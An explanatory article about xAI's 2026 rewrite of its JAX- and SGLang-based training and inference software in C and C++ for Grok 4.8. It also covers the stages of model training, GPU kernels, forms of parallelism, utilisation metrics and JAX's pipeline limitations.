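# xAI's replacement of JAX and SGLang with its own C and C++ software for Grok 4.8

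## What software does it take to train and serve a language model?

Elon Musk said on 10 November 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had replaced JAX and SGLang with C and C++ systems for reinforcement learning and inference on its new model, Grok 4.8, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*. JAX is Google's Python framework for numerical programs such as model training, and SGLang is an open-source engine that runs a model to answer many requests at once.

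Musk founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it was buying xAI. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) put the merged company's reported value at 1.25 trillion dollars. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). EconoTimes was still using "xAI" in November, and below, "xAI" means the company both before and after the change. xAI also rents out computing capacity. Axios' *Scoop* noted that it trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity it was leasing to Anthropic and Google, so slow software wastes chip time that xAI could otherwise sell.

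### From pretraining to serving

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets most of the weights. In each training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and measures how badly the model predicted each token. It then works backward through the same arithmetic to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts every weight slightly. A training run repeats this step a great many times. The program that does this is called a training framework. Until the rewrite, xAI's was JAX plus whatever the company had built on top of it.

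Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, runs the same loop on sample prompts and prepared answers, with almost no change to the training code. Engineers use it mainly to get responses into a form that suits users, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) explains. The prepared answers now often come from another model, and running that model requires the second kind of software, the inference engine.

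Reinforcement learning needs training and inference software at the same time. The model generates its own attempts, known as rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The training code then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the new weights must go back to the inference engine, which generates the next rollouts. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) describes a setup in which a single rollout can run for many hours while learning continues across tens of thousands of GPUs. An undated job advert for this work, SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, lists Python, C++ and Rust, the frameworks PyTorch and JAX, and, as a preferred extra, experience developing inference engines such as SGLang or vLLM.

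Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, went through the stages in this order. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company first did a supplemental training run, longer than the one for Grok 4.5, on curated model-generated data and engineering data. For the SFT stage, it had Grok 4.5 regenerate the example answers and used model-based checks to remove problematic ones. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from office work to web development.

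Inference runs the trained model using only the forward pass. The model produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next. Each token takes about a third of the arithmetic it takes in training, but the chip has to read the weights from memory again on each run. An inference engine therefore processes many requests together, so that they share each read of the weights. It also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them.

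### Chips, kernels and number formats

Most of the arithmetic in all these stages is matrix multiplication, usually done on a GPU. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a GPU as a set of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, attached to fast memory. By its figures, the matrix units in Nvidia's H100, an older model, perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 66 trillion for the general-purpose cores. The chips relevant to xAI's rewrite are in the GB300, a newer Nvidia system that pairs Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs.

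A kernel is a single program that runs on a GPU. One kernel multiplies two matrices, another rescales a row of numbers, and a forward pass is a long series of them. Each kernel normally reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its output back there, which can take longer than the arithmetic. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025) warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily deliver a tenth of that if it spends its time moving parameters. One remedy is to fuse several kernels into one, so that the intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

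No large model fits on one chip, so the GPUs also have to exchange data. Inside a GB300 rack, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry about 7.2 terabits a second in each direction for every GPU. Traffic between racks goes through network cards. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reports that these cards run at 800 gigabits a second in the cluster for which Musk says xAI wrote its software. That is about a ninth of the NVLink rate. A communication step in which many GPUs exchange or add up data together is called a collective. The two most common are the all-reduce, which leaves every GPU with the sum of what all of them held, and the all-gather, which leaves every GPU with a complete copy of an array that had been split across them.

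Memory use and speed also depend on how many bits each number takes. A weight in a 16-bit format takes two bytes. An 8-bit format halves the memory and network traffic, a 4-bit format halves them again, and recent GPUs also do arithmetic faster in the narrower formats. Narrower formats are less precise. Four bits can represent at most sixteen different values, so 4-bit formats usually add a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Engineers mix formats according to how much precision each part of the model needs. In DeepSeek-V4.1, a Chinese model from September 2026, each layer stores its intermediate results for the latest 128 positions in 8 bits, while selected layers keep a compressed 4-bit record of earlier text, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026). Each format needs kernels that can read it, which is a good part of why inference engines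 keep changing.

### Splitting the work

Musk has put Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). At 16 bits each, the weights alone would take up five terabytes. Training needs more memory because the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) keeps running averages for every weight. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the book by Austin and colleagues, counts ten bytes per parameter with Adam, a common optimiser: two for the weight and eight for the averages. If xAI used something similar, the total would be 25 terabytes. Each GPU in a GB300 has less than 0.3 terabytes of memory, so it would take more than eighty GPUs just to store the weights and averages, before processing any text.

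There are four main ways to divide the job. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs works on a different share of the batch with the same weights, and a collective adds up the groups' corrections before the weights change. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of every weight matrix and exchange partial results inside each layer. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, and the software sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds consecutive layers, and small batches pass from group to group as on an assembly line.

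These forms of parallelism put very different loads on the network. In data parallelism, the sums can run in the background while the backward pass continues. In tensor parallelism, a layer cannot start until the exchange before it has finished, so engineers tend to keep it within the fast connections of a rack. A pipeline sends little data, but some groups of chips sit idle while it fills and drains. Large runs combine several of these methods. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 8,960 of Google's TPU chips, *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of the same book, arrives at four-way tensor parallelism combined with roughly 2,048-way data parallelism, in a variant where each chip stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest just before use. The best mix depends on the chip, network and batch size, so a person or a compiler has to work it out again for each machine.

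### The layers of a stack, and what "bare metal" can mean

The stack is all the software between a model's mathematical description and the chips that run it. Suppose a researcher writes one line of Python that multiplies two matrices. The framework, JAX or PyTorch, records the line as an operation on arrays and works out the matching operations for the backward pass. A compiler, XLA in JAX's case, turns the recorded operations into kernels. It generates some kernels itself and inserts calls to libraries for others, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication or NCCL for collectives. Nvidia's driver loads the kernels onto the GPU, allocates memory and queues the work, and the GPU executes it.

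Python is only the top layer of this software. The code that reaches the GPU is already machine code, and XLA and Nvidia's libraries are largely C++. In a well-built training program, Python just queues work for the GPU, so its slowness doesn't delay the GPU as long as Python stays ahead. But when kernels are very short, as they often are in token-by-token generation, the GPU can finish them faster than Python queues more, and then sit idle.

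C is a small language that compiles directly to machine code and leaves the programmer to manage memory by hand. C++ grew out of C and adds ways of organising larger programs. Ordinary C runs on the CPU. Programmers usually write code for Nvidia GPUs in CUDA, an extension of C++, so a stack "written in C" for Nvidia chips almost certainly also contains CUDA or something lower-level. C most plausibly replaces the code that controls which kernel runs when, where each array sits in memory and when data crosses the network.

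Musk's phrase for the new stack, "bare metal", is even less precise. Cloud companies use it for a server rented without a layer of virtual machines. Musk seems to mean that there are few layers of software above the hardware. Some are still necessary, because the machines need an operating system and the GPUs need Nvidia's driver.

Engineers can also write low-level code without leaving a Python-based system such as SGLang. In July 2026, LMSYS (2026) described how SGLang's developers had fused three steps of a model named Inkling into a single kernel and had written all-reduce kernels up to 2.1 times as fast as one that comes with PyTorch. If xAI's stack is faster, the gain has to come from better kernels, better overlap of communication with arithmetic, or fewer gaps between kernels, and replacing Python with C directly helps only with the gaps.

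Researchers have relied on hand-written code before. Alex Krizhevsky wrote his own CUDA code to make image-recognition networks fast, and Austin and colleagues recall that within a couple of years, libraries such as Theano and TensorFlow had made that unnecessary for most people. They describe a cycle in which the field alternates between work on systems and work on convenient software.

### Measuring how well the chips are used

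The usual yardstick for a training stack is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU: the arithmetic a model needs per second of training, divided by the most the chips could do. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication.) For a language model a good approximation is

$$\text{MFU} \approx \frac{6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}$$

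The six is the number of operations per active parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes two, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four, because it computes both a correction for the weight and an error signal for the previous layer. "Active" parameters are those that a token uses, so a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token counts as 50 billion.

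For example, a 70-billion-parameter model without experts might train on 1,000 H100s at a total of 900,000 tokens a second. This requires 6 × 70 billion × 900,000, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. The chips' combined 16-bit peak is 9.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the MFU is about 38 per cent.

With the model, the data and the chips fixed, training time is inversely proportional to MFU. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens with those 8,960 TPU chips would take about 44 days at 40 per cent MFU. At 20 per cent, it would take about 88 days. According to *Performance metrics*, part of the manual for MaxText, Google's open-source JAX training code, a run at 25 per cent could in principle go four times as fast, though 100 per cent is not practical.

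MFU counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, and that repeated work keeps a chip busy without raising its MFU. Comparing two companies' figures also needs care, because both the operation count and the peak can be calculated differently. The factor of six leaves out the operations in attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) that grow with the square of the text's length. By MaxText's estimate, attention accounts for about 10 per cent of the operations at 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90 per cent at 128,000. MaxText used to count twice as many attention operations as it does now, because it included pairs of tokens that the model never compares. The peak depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in 8 bits as in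 16, so the run above has an MFU of 38 per cent against the 16-bit peak and 19 per cent against the 8-bit peak.

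## What has Musk said about the rewrite?

Most public information about the new software comes from short posts and replies Musk wrote on X between May and December 2026. He described it a little differently each time, partly because the work was still in progress.

### May: a training stack in C for Grok 5

On 28 May Musk wrote that SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, had "almost finished writing V1.0 of an in-house AI training stack in C". He added that it "exact-maps to 220k GB300s with 800G NICs" (network cards), makes heavy use of pipeline parallelism and gets as close to bare metal as possible. "Exact-maps" probably means that the engineers decided in advance, for that one cluster, which GPUs hold which layers, what each GPU sends on, and when. JAX has to work without a fixed layout because people run it on anything from a laptop to thousands of chips. Pipeline parallelism suits such a large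 cluster because it puts little load on the network.

In the same post, Musk put the "potential speed improvement vs JAX for large training runs" at over an order of magnitude, meaning more than ten times. He didn't say whether he meant tokens per second, MFU or the length of a whole run, or how well tuned the JAX program in the comparison was. The software was unfinished, so his figure was a forecast. Whether a gain that large was possible depends on how much of the chips' capacity xAI was already using, which was 11 per cent according to an internal memo.

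According to Tesla North, Musk added in replies that day that xAI would train Grok 5 with the stack, which also contained a small amount of C++. He also said an inference stack in C would follow, so that xAI could run reinforcement learning at high speed on the same block of Nvidia hardware. The replacement for SGLang was therefore still a plan in May.

It isn't clear how Grok 5 was going to use the new stack. ITBear's *Grok 5迟迟未至，马斯克的10万亿参数豪赌何时兑现* (2026) reports that Musk said on 8 April that xAI's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, two of them with 6 and 10 trillion parameters. He left open which would become Grok 5. Those runs began before version 1.0 of the new stack was ready, so they presumably started on JAX. If one of them was the future Grok 5, xAI would have had to move it to the new software partway through training or start again.

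At the end of June, Musk wrote that dozens of top engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, and Starship, its largest rocket, were spending much of their time on AI, and that this was speeding up work on xAI's models and tools. His post appears in SpaceX资讯 (2026), *太空人做“硅基人*, a stock-forum copy of a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. He also promised a new model "trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. All eleven of Musk's original co-founders at xAI had left by the time he wrote the post.

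### September: the stack moves to Grok 4.8

In mid-September Musk linked the new software to a different model, Grok 4.8. He wrote that the model would have 2.5 trillion parameters and that xAI was training it on a new C++ stack. He said the model would finish training that week and then start reinforcement learning. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported the post on 14 September.

Musk still had higher hopes for Grok 5 than for Grok 4.8. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported his replies a day later. He expected Grok 4.8 to be a clear improvement, and said Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable and Grok 5 might surpass everything. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to artificial general intelligence, he answered that Grok 5 would be the model to reach it.

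Grok 4.7 had not been released at that point. Musk had promised it for 12 September, then delayed it by a few days. IT之家 reported that the delay was probably because reinforcement learning had penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and failed to check its work carefully. xAI released it on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new base model, larger than Grok 4.6's, and a longer reinforcement learning run weighted toward problems that take many hours. Musk had mentioned the C++ stack only in connection with Grok 4.8, so Grok 4.7 was probably still built with the old software. If so, xAI was running two stacks in September.

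### November and December: reinforcement learning and a limited rollout

Musk made his statement about JAX and SGLang on 10 November, along with an update on Grok 4.8. EconoTimes reported that the model had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning, and that its evaluation scores were rising. The rewrite was one reason development had taken longer. xAI had also extensively revised the data for supervised fine-tuning. Musk called Grok 4.8 a major departure from Grok 4.7 but said its current state didn't impress him.

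A user asked that day whether it could compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. "Not as good," Musk replied, calling Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. According to ITBear, he thought Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5, perhaps in another two or three months.

In mid-November, Musk spoke of a soft rollout of Grok 4.8 later that week to some users of Grok Bot, xAI's assistant for office tasks, with one or two weeks of polishing to follow, according to Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*. Two weeks passed without a general release. On 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) relayed reports that users were testing several variants of Grok 4.8 through Grok Bot.

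In December, Musk said the team had spent about six to eight months rewriting the training, reinforcement learning and inference software from scratch in C and C++, ITBear reported. Engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship software took part, according to the same report. Musk expected new models to benefit from the work gradually.

The estimate of six to eight months is hard to reconcile with Musk's earlier posts. On 10 November he described the replacement as already done. If the work ended around then, it began between early March and early May. He called the training part almost finished less than three months after the earlier date and less than three weeks after the later one. Eight months is therefore easier to believe than six, unless the work ended well before November. An early March start would also be about a month after SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI.

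As of 6 December, xAI had not announced a release date for Grok 4.8. Schock traced a rumoured date of 9 December through TestingCatalog, a site that follows unreleased AI products, to a teaser image with a large, pale "9" in one corner. An X user had mistaken the number for a date. xAI's release notes for developers still listed Grok 4.7 as the newest text model. On 7 December, ITBear described several versions of Grok 4.8 as being in beta.

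### How the statements fit together

| Date in 2026 | Language | Part of the stack | Model | Speed compared with JAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | C, with a little C++ | Training, with inference to follow | Grok 5 | "Potential" gain of more than ten times |
| Mid-September | C++ | Training | Grok 4.8 | No figure |
| 10 November | C and C++ | Reinforcement learning and inference | Grok 4.8 | No figure |
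| December | C and C++ | Training, reinforcement learning and inference | New models in general | No figure |

The change from C to C++ probably means little, since a stack for Nvidia GPUs was always likely to contain CUDA. The balance between the two languages may also have shifted as the team grew and the project expanded to include reinforcement learning and inference.

It is less clear which stages of Grok 4.8's training used the new code. In September, while the model was still in pretraining, Musk said that xAI was training it on the new stack. In November he mentioned only reinforcement learning and inference. The simplest explanation is that xAI introduced the parts in the order he had announced in May. In that case, the new training stack handled pretraining, and by November the team had also replaced the JAX and SGLang code that reinforcement learning depended on. His December account,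 which covers all three parts, fits this explanation. But some of the pretraining may have run on JAX, since he has never said when Grok 4.8 switched to the new stack.

In May Musk called the tenfold gain "potential", and he doesn't seem to have given a measurement since. It is still the only public figure for the stack's speed, and it predates the first large model trained on the stack. By November xAI had finished pretraining a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, so its engineers must know how many tokens the chips processed per second, but Musk may prefer to keep that number from competitors.

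In mid-September, Musk said that reinforcement learning for Grok 4.8 was days away. On 10 November, about eight weeks later, he said that the model had entered it. The delay may have been shorter than that, because he didn't say the run had just begun, and by then scores were already rising and he was planning to give some users access within days. He may also have been referring to different variants, since "Grok 4.8" covers several.

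Musk called the rewrite only "one reason" for the longer development and gave no breakdown. If the slip was anything like eight weeks, likely causes include a pretraining overrun and late inference software, since reinforcement learning can't begin without an engine to generate rollouts. xAI could have used SGLang in the meantime, but its engineers would have had to connect it to the new training code and later discard that work. The revised fine-tuning data could also have caused a delay, because supervised fine-tuning comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

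The release dates also show a delay. Grok 4.7 came out 40 days after Grok 4.6. By 6 December, 76 days after Grok 4.7, there had been no general release of Grok 4.8, although Musk had promised a new model every month. The delay is consistent with a time-consuming change of software, but Grok 4.7 was delayed too, for a reason unrelated to C or C++.

### What xAI has not disclosed

xAI has published no code for the new stack, no technical report and no benchmark of its speed. Grok 4.8 has no published scores either. According to Schock, Musk said that xAI was not optimising for benchmarks, and he gave no numbers for the rising evaluations. Its price is also unknown. Grok 4.7 costs 2 dollars per million input tokens and 6 dollars per million output tokens, and SpaceXAI serves it at the same price and speed as Grok 4.6. A similar price for Grok 4.8 would be a weak hint that the new inference engine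 is efficient, since Musk could also choose to sell the model at a loss.

The size of the team is unknown. The "dozens" of engineers in Musk's June post were working on AI in general, and he didn't say how many were writing the stack or how many of xAI's own staff worked with them.

Musk has also not said how much of Nvidia's software the new stack still uses. "From scratch" could mean that xAI wrote its own matrix multiplication kernels and collectives. It could also mean a much smaller project, in which new C code calls Nvidia's cuBLAS and NCCL libraries, much as XLA does.

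It is also unclear how many chips trained Grok 4.8. Musk's figure of 220,000 GB300s described the cluster that the stack was written for, and xAI shares some of its hardware. According to SpaceX filings cited by ITBear, Colossus II supplies computing capacity to Anthropic while also training Grok 5, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Grok 4.8 may have been trained on a different cluster from the one in the May post, or on only some of that cluster's chips.

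Musk tied the replacement of SGLang to Grok 4.8 and hasn't said whether Grok 4.7 and the older models that customers pay for today have moved to the new engine. Moving them would take extra work wherever their architecture differs from Grok 4.8's, so xAI may well be keeping SGLang for them until it retires them. The xAI job advert that mentions SGLang is undated, so it doesn't show whether xAI still uses it.

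## What did JAX do for xAI?

xAI built its first models with JAX. On 3 November 2023, xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described a custom stack for training and inference, based on Kubernetes, Rust and JAX. Kubernetes is an open-source system that assigns programs to machines and restarts them when they fail. Rust is a low-level language about as fast as C++, with a compiler that rejects many common memory errors. JAX did the model's arithmetic, and xAI used Rust for the infrastructure around it. Much of that infrastructure dealt with broken hardware. The company was training on tens of thousands of GPUs at once, and a loose connection or a flipped bit in one of them could derail the whole run. xAI said it had kept MFU high despite such failures, but gave no figure.

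xAI was already writing low-level code in Rust in 2023. The 2026 rewrite changed the software that does the arithmetic and spreads it across the GPUs. Musk doesn't seem to have said what became of the Rust code.

In March 2024 xAI released the weights of Grok-1, its first large model. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the model had 314 billion parameters, a quarter of them active for any one token, and finished pretraining in October 2023. The JAX code that came with the weights could run the model but not train it. In the instructions, xAI called the mixture-of-experts layer inefficient and explained that a simple version let people check the model without custom kernels. Grok-1 needs only two of its eight experts for each token, but the released model code (xAI, 2024) makes two copies of each token, runs both through all eight experts and keeps one result per copy, which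 is eight times the arithmetic needed. xAI could hardly have trained a large model that way, so it probably already had its own custom kernels.

There is little public evidence about xAI's JAX code after Grok-1. Lockwood's September 2025 notes on companies that have disclosed using JAX cite only the Grok-1 release for xAI. The undated job advert names JAX alongside PyTorch, and Musk used JAX as his comparison in May 2026.

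### From Python to machine code

An engineer using JAX writes the model as a Python function. The function takes the weights and a batch of text and returns the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. JAX first traces the function, which means running it with placeholders that have a size and a number format but no values, and recording every array operation in a list called a jaxpr.

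XLA then compiles the list into machine code. This happens the first time a program calls the function, and later calls reuse the compiled code, according to *Using the Whole Slice* (2026), a paper on running the protein-folding model AlphaFold2 on TPUs. A training run may take hundreds of thousands of steps, but Python goes through the function's body only once. After that, Python only launches the compiled program at each step, so its slowness matters little in training.

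Before compilation, JAX also derives the backward pass. The engineer asks for the gradients, which are the numbers that tell the optimiser how the loss would change with each weight. JAX has a rule for every basic operation and applies the rules in reverse order, starting from the loss. For a layer that multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $Y$, with loss $L$, the rules are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W^{\top}$$

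The left-hand result is the correction for the weights, and the right-hand one is the error signal for the previous layer.

JAX can differentiate communication too. JAX's *Manual parallelism with shard_map* lists which collective the backward pass needs for each collective in the forward pass. If the forward pass contains an all-gather, for example, the backward pass contains a reduce-scatter, which adds up arrays from all GPUs and leaves each GPU with one slice of the sum. In a handwritten stack, engineers have to work out these pairs themselves.

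XLA receives the program as a graph, with operations as nodes and arrays as the connections between them. Where it can, it fuses neighbouring operations into one kernel, such as a rescaling followed by an addition. It also plans memory in advance, giving each array a place and reusing the space once no later operation uses the array. This planning depends on fixed array sizes, so JAX has to trace and compile the function again if an engineer changes the batch size or the text length.

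### A matrix product on four GPUs

The engineer writes the function as if it ran on one enormous chip. To spread the calculation over many GPUs, the engineer arranges them in a grid, called a mesh, and names each axis. For each important array, the engineer then specifies which axis of the array to split across which axis of the mesh. A part of the compiler called the partitioner works out what each GPU has to compute and inserts the collectives. For most of JAX's history, the partitioner was GSPMD, which Xu, Lee and colleagues built at Google as an extension of XLA (*GSPMD*, 2021).

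JAX's *Distributed arrays and automatic parallelization* includes a small example, the product of a matrix A with 8 rows and 4 columns and a matrix B with 4 rows and 16 columns. A contains the numbers from 0 to 31 and B the numbers from 0 to 63, row by row. The first row of A is therefore 0, 1, 2, 3, and the first column of B is 0, 16, 32, 48. Suppose the engineer splits A by columns and B by rows over four GPUs:

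| GPU | Part of A | Part of B | Contribution to the top-left entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column 1 | Row 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| 2 | Column 2 | Row 2 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| 3 | Column 3 | Row 3 | 2 × 32 = 64 |
| 4 | Column 4 | Row 4 | 3 × 48 = 144 |

Each GPU multiplies its column by its row and gets a full-size 8-by-16 matrix, but every entry lacks the other three GPUs' contributions. The correct top-left entry, 224, is the sum of the four GPUs' top-left entries.

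The collective depends on where the result has to go. If every GPU needs the whole result, the compiler inserts an all-reduce. If each GPU needs only two of the eight rows, the compiler can use a reduce-scatter, which Xu and colleagues estimate needs about half as much communication. The engineer can also postpone the addition. In JAX's "explicit" mode, the program stops with an error unless the engineer chooses one of these options. In its "automatic" mode, the compiler chooses, and in the documentation's example it left a full copy of the result on every GPU.

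Other ways of splitting the matrices need different communication. If each GPU held two rows of A and all of B, it could compute two rows of the result without exchanging data. The forward pass in data parallelism works this way, with A as the batch and B as the weights.

The released Grok-1 code uses the layout in the table. Within each expert, xAI split the first weight matrices by columns and the last one by rows. The output a GPU computes with its slice of the first matrices is the input it needs for its part of the last one, so the GPUs add up their results only once, at the end. xAI wrote this sum, called an all-reduce, by hand in the expert layer. Elsewhere it mostly gave JAX a list of layouts and left the communication to the compiler.

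Engineers need to annotate only a few arrays. GSPMD carries their choices forward and backward through the graph until every array has a layout. It starts with operations that work entry by entry, because those need no communication if their inputs and outputs are split the same way. Xu and colleagues needed seven annotations per layer for a large language model, covering about 0.7 per cent of its arrays. They used 50 to 62 per cent of the computing capacity of up to 2,048 TPU cores, with models of up to a trillion parameters.

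The method also works for small teams. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a paper on a model for the Luganda language, sets up data and tensor parallelism with a mesh and a few layout declarations, without any communication code. A newer partitioner, Shardy, was due to fully replace GSPMD in March 2026, according to JAX's migration guide. With Shardy, engineers still declare layouts and the compiler still inserts the collectives.

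### Taking control back from the compiler

Automatic partitioning is convenient as long as the compiler chooses well. When it doesn't, engineers add more annotations to push it towards the layout they want. JAX's *Explicit sharding (a.k.a. “sharding in types”)* calls this "compiler tickling". A January 2023 design document by sholto, sharadmv and colleagues, *shmap (shard_map) for simple per-device code*, proposed a manual alternative for people who already know what they want.

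With shard_map, the engineer writes the code that each GPU runs. In the example above, the function would receive one column of A and one row of B, multiply them, and explicitly call the all-reduce or reduce-scatter. Engineers can also mix the two styles, controlling communication between groups of GPUs by hand and leaving communication within each group to the compiler. XLA still compiles the result, so it partly determines when each transfer starts.

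Pallas, another part of JAX, lets programmers write individual kernels. The programmer decides which block of an array the GPU loads into its fast on-chip memory and what the GPU does with it. JAX programs can also call kernels written in CUDA. An engineer can therefore replace one slow operation and keep automatic differentiation for everything else, as long as they also supply a backward version of the new kernel.

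xAI could have had handwritten kernels and handwritten communication without leaving JAX. Neither shard_map nor Pallas, however, changes the usual arrangement in which every GPU runs the same program.

### Why pipelines are awkward in JAX

Engineers call this arrangement SPMD, for "single program, multiple data". Xu and colleagues chose it for GSPMD because they wanted to use thousands of chips, and compiling a separate program for each would have been far too slow. SPMD suits data and tensor parallelism well because all the GPUs do the same operations on different slices of the arrays.

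In a pipeline, different GPUs hold different layers. In the more efficient schedules, some GPUs also run the forward pass on one small batch while others run the backward pass on an earlier one. Xu and colleagues expressed a simple pipeline as a single program. They stacked the weights of all the stages into one array and split it so that each group of chips held one stage. In each iteration of a loop, all the groups apply their stages at the same time and pass their results to the next group. A group that has no data to process yet computes on padding and discards the result.

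This only works if all the stages have the same structure. In real models, the first and last stages often differ, because the first layers turn tokens into numbers and the last layers turn numbers into predictions. The loop also makes every group wait for the slowest one in each iteration. Because JAX derives the backward pass by reversing the loop, no group can start working backward until the whole forward loop has finished. Until then, the chips have to store intermediate results for every small batch, or discard them and recompute them later.

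These drawbacks matter more on GPUs than on TPUs. Xu and colleagues used TPUs with fast links across many machines, so tensor and data parallelism alone often kept the chips busy. They noted that pipelines might be more useful on GPUs, where fast links usually ended at the edge of a server. In a GB300 system the fast links extend across a rack, but a cluster of 220,000 GPUs has thousands of racks. Musk plans to rely heavily on pipelines, which are one of JAX's weaker areas. The Grok-1 code doesn't divide the model by layers, though xAI may have done so in training.

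### JaxPP and later attempts

Nvidia has tried to fix this limitation without giving up JAX. *Scaling Deep Learning Training with MPMD Pipeline Parallelism* (Xhebraj, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents JaxPP, a system in which different groups of GPUs can run different programs (MPMD stands for "multiple program, multiple data"). The engineer marks where each stage of the model ends and supplies a schedule listing which stage each group runs on which small batch. JAX traces and differentiates the model as usual. JaxPP then cuts the traced program into separate tasks, and XLA compiles each task for the group of GPUs that will run it.

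JaxPP also works out which results one group has to send to another. If these transfers happen in the wrong order, two groups can each wait for the other forever. JaxPP avoids this by scheduling a send and its matching receive together, as soon as the data exists. It deletes intermediate results once no task needs them. A controlling Python process starts each training step with a single message to each group, so the GPUs don't wait for Python between tasks.

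Xhebraj and colleagues used four systems to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 128 H100 GPUs. NeMo is Nvidia's training framework and isn't based on JAX. Fully sharded data parallelism is a form of data parallelism in which each GPU stores only a slice of the weights.

| System | Seconds per step | Trillion operations per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| JAX, single-program pipeline | 13.96 | 316 |
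| JAX, fully sharded data parallelism | 10.70 | 412 |
| JaxPP | 9.64 | 457 |
| NeMo | 9.78 | 500 |

JaxPP was 44.6 per cent faster than the single-program pipeline, though the two runs divided the model differently. Avoiding repeated computation saved about 20 per cent of the step time, and sending data in the background accounted for much of the remaining speedup. JaxPP reached about 46 per cent of the H100's peak.

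The most important comparison for xAI is with data parallelism, since a JAX user could have chosen that instead of a pipeline. JaxPP's advantage over data parallelism was only 11 per cent, though Xhebraj and colleagues put it at up to 16 per cent in the version published in 2025. JaxPP had practically no advantage with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model. The advantage also didn't grow with the number of GPUs. For GPT-3 it was 11 per cent on 64 GPUs and 10 per cent on 1,024. But 1,024 GPUs is less than half a per cent of the cluster that Musk described, and network traffic could be a much bigger problem in a cluster that large.

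The comparison with NeMo is less clear. Xhebraj and colleagues reported that JaxPP reached 91.4 per cent of NeMo's speed on GPT-3, measured in operations per second. But JaxPP was slightly faster by their step times, with the same batch size, so their table may contain an error or the two systems may count operations differently. On Llama 2, both measures put JaxPP at about 83 per cent of NeMo's speed. Xhebraj and colleagues pointed to NeMo's high-performance kernels as an explanation. JaxPP used no custom kernels except Nvidia's library code for attention, so better kernels would probably close some of the gap without a change of framework.

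Others have since worked on the same problem. In June 2025, JoelWee (2025) announced *Shardy:MPMD*, a proposal that lets engineers keep writing as if for a single device while JAX compiles the model into several XLA programs. Nvidia has built MultiMesh, an extension of JAX and XLA for pipelines. NVIDIA's *MultiMesh for JAX Architeture Overview* says the more efficient schedules require separate programs. *Hetu v2* (2025), a paper on another training system, argues for keeping the single program, because it is simpler and scales well, and adding annotations that let parts of the machine behave differently.

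None of these was an obvious choice for a company training its largest models. JoelWee called the new JAX interface experimental. AMD keeps its own copy of JaxPP, and ROCm's *JaxPP* page warns that the interfaces are unstable. Even if xAI had stayed with JAX, it would have had to rely on unfinished software or write a good deal of its own to run complicated pipelines in early 2026.

### What comes free, and what stays hidden

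Automatic gradients are probably the biggest convenience xAI gave up. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer in JAX writes only the forward pass and can test the idea the same day. In a C stack, someone has to write the backward pass too, and a mistake there may make the model learn a little worse without crashing the program. xAI could have built its own tool to generate gradients, but Musk hasn't mentioned one.

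JAX also makes it easy to change a model's size or layout. Engineers can give the axes of their arrays names such as "batch" and keep a separate list that maps those names to the device mesh. To try a different mix of data and tensor parallelism, they only need to edit the list. This suits a company that promises a new model every month. With a stack mapped exactly to one cluster, changing the number of layers may require replanning the whole pipeline.

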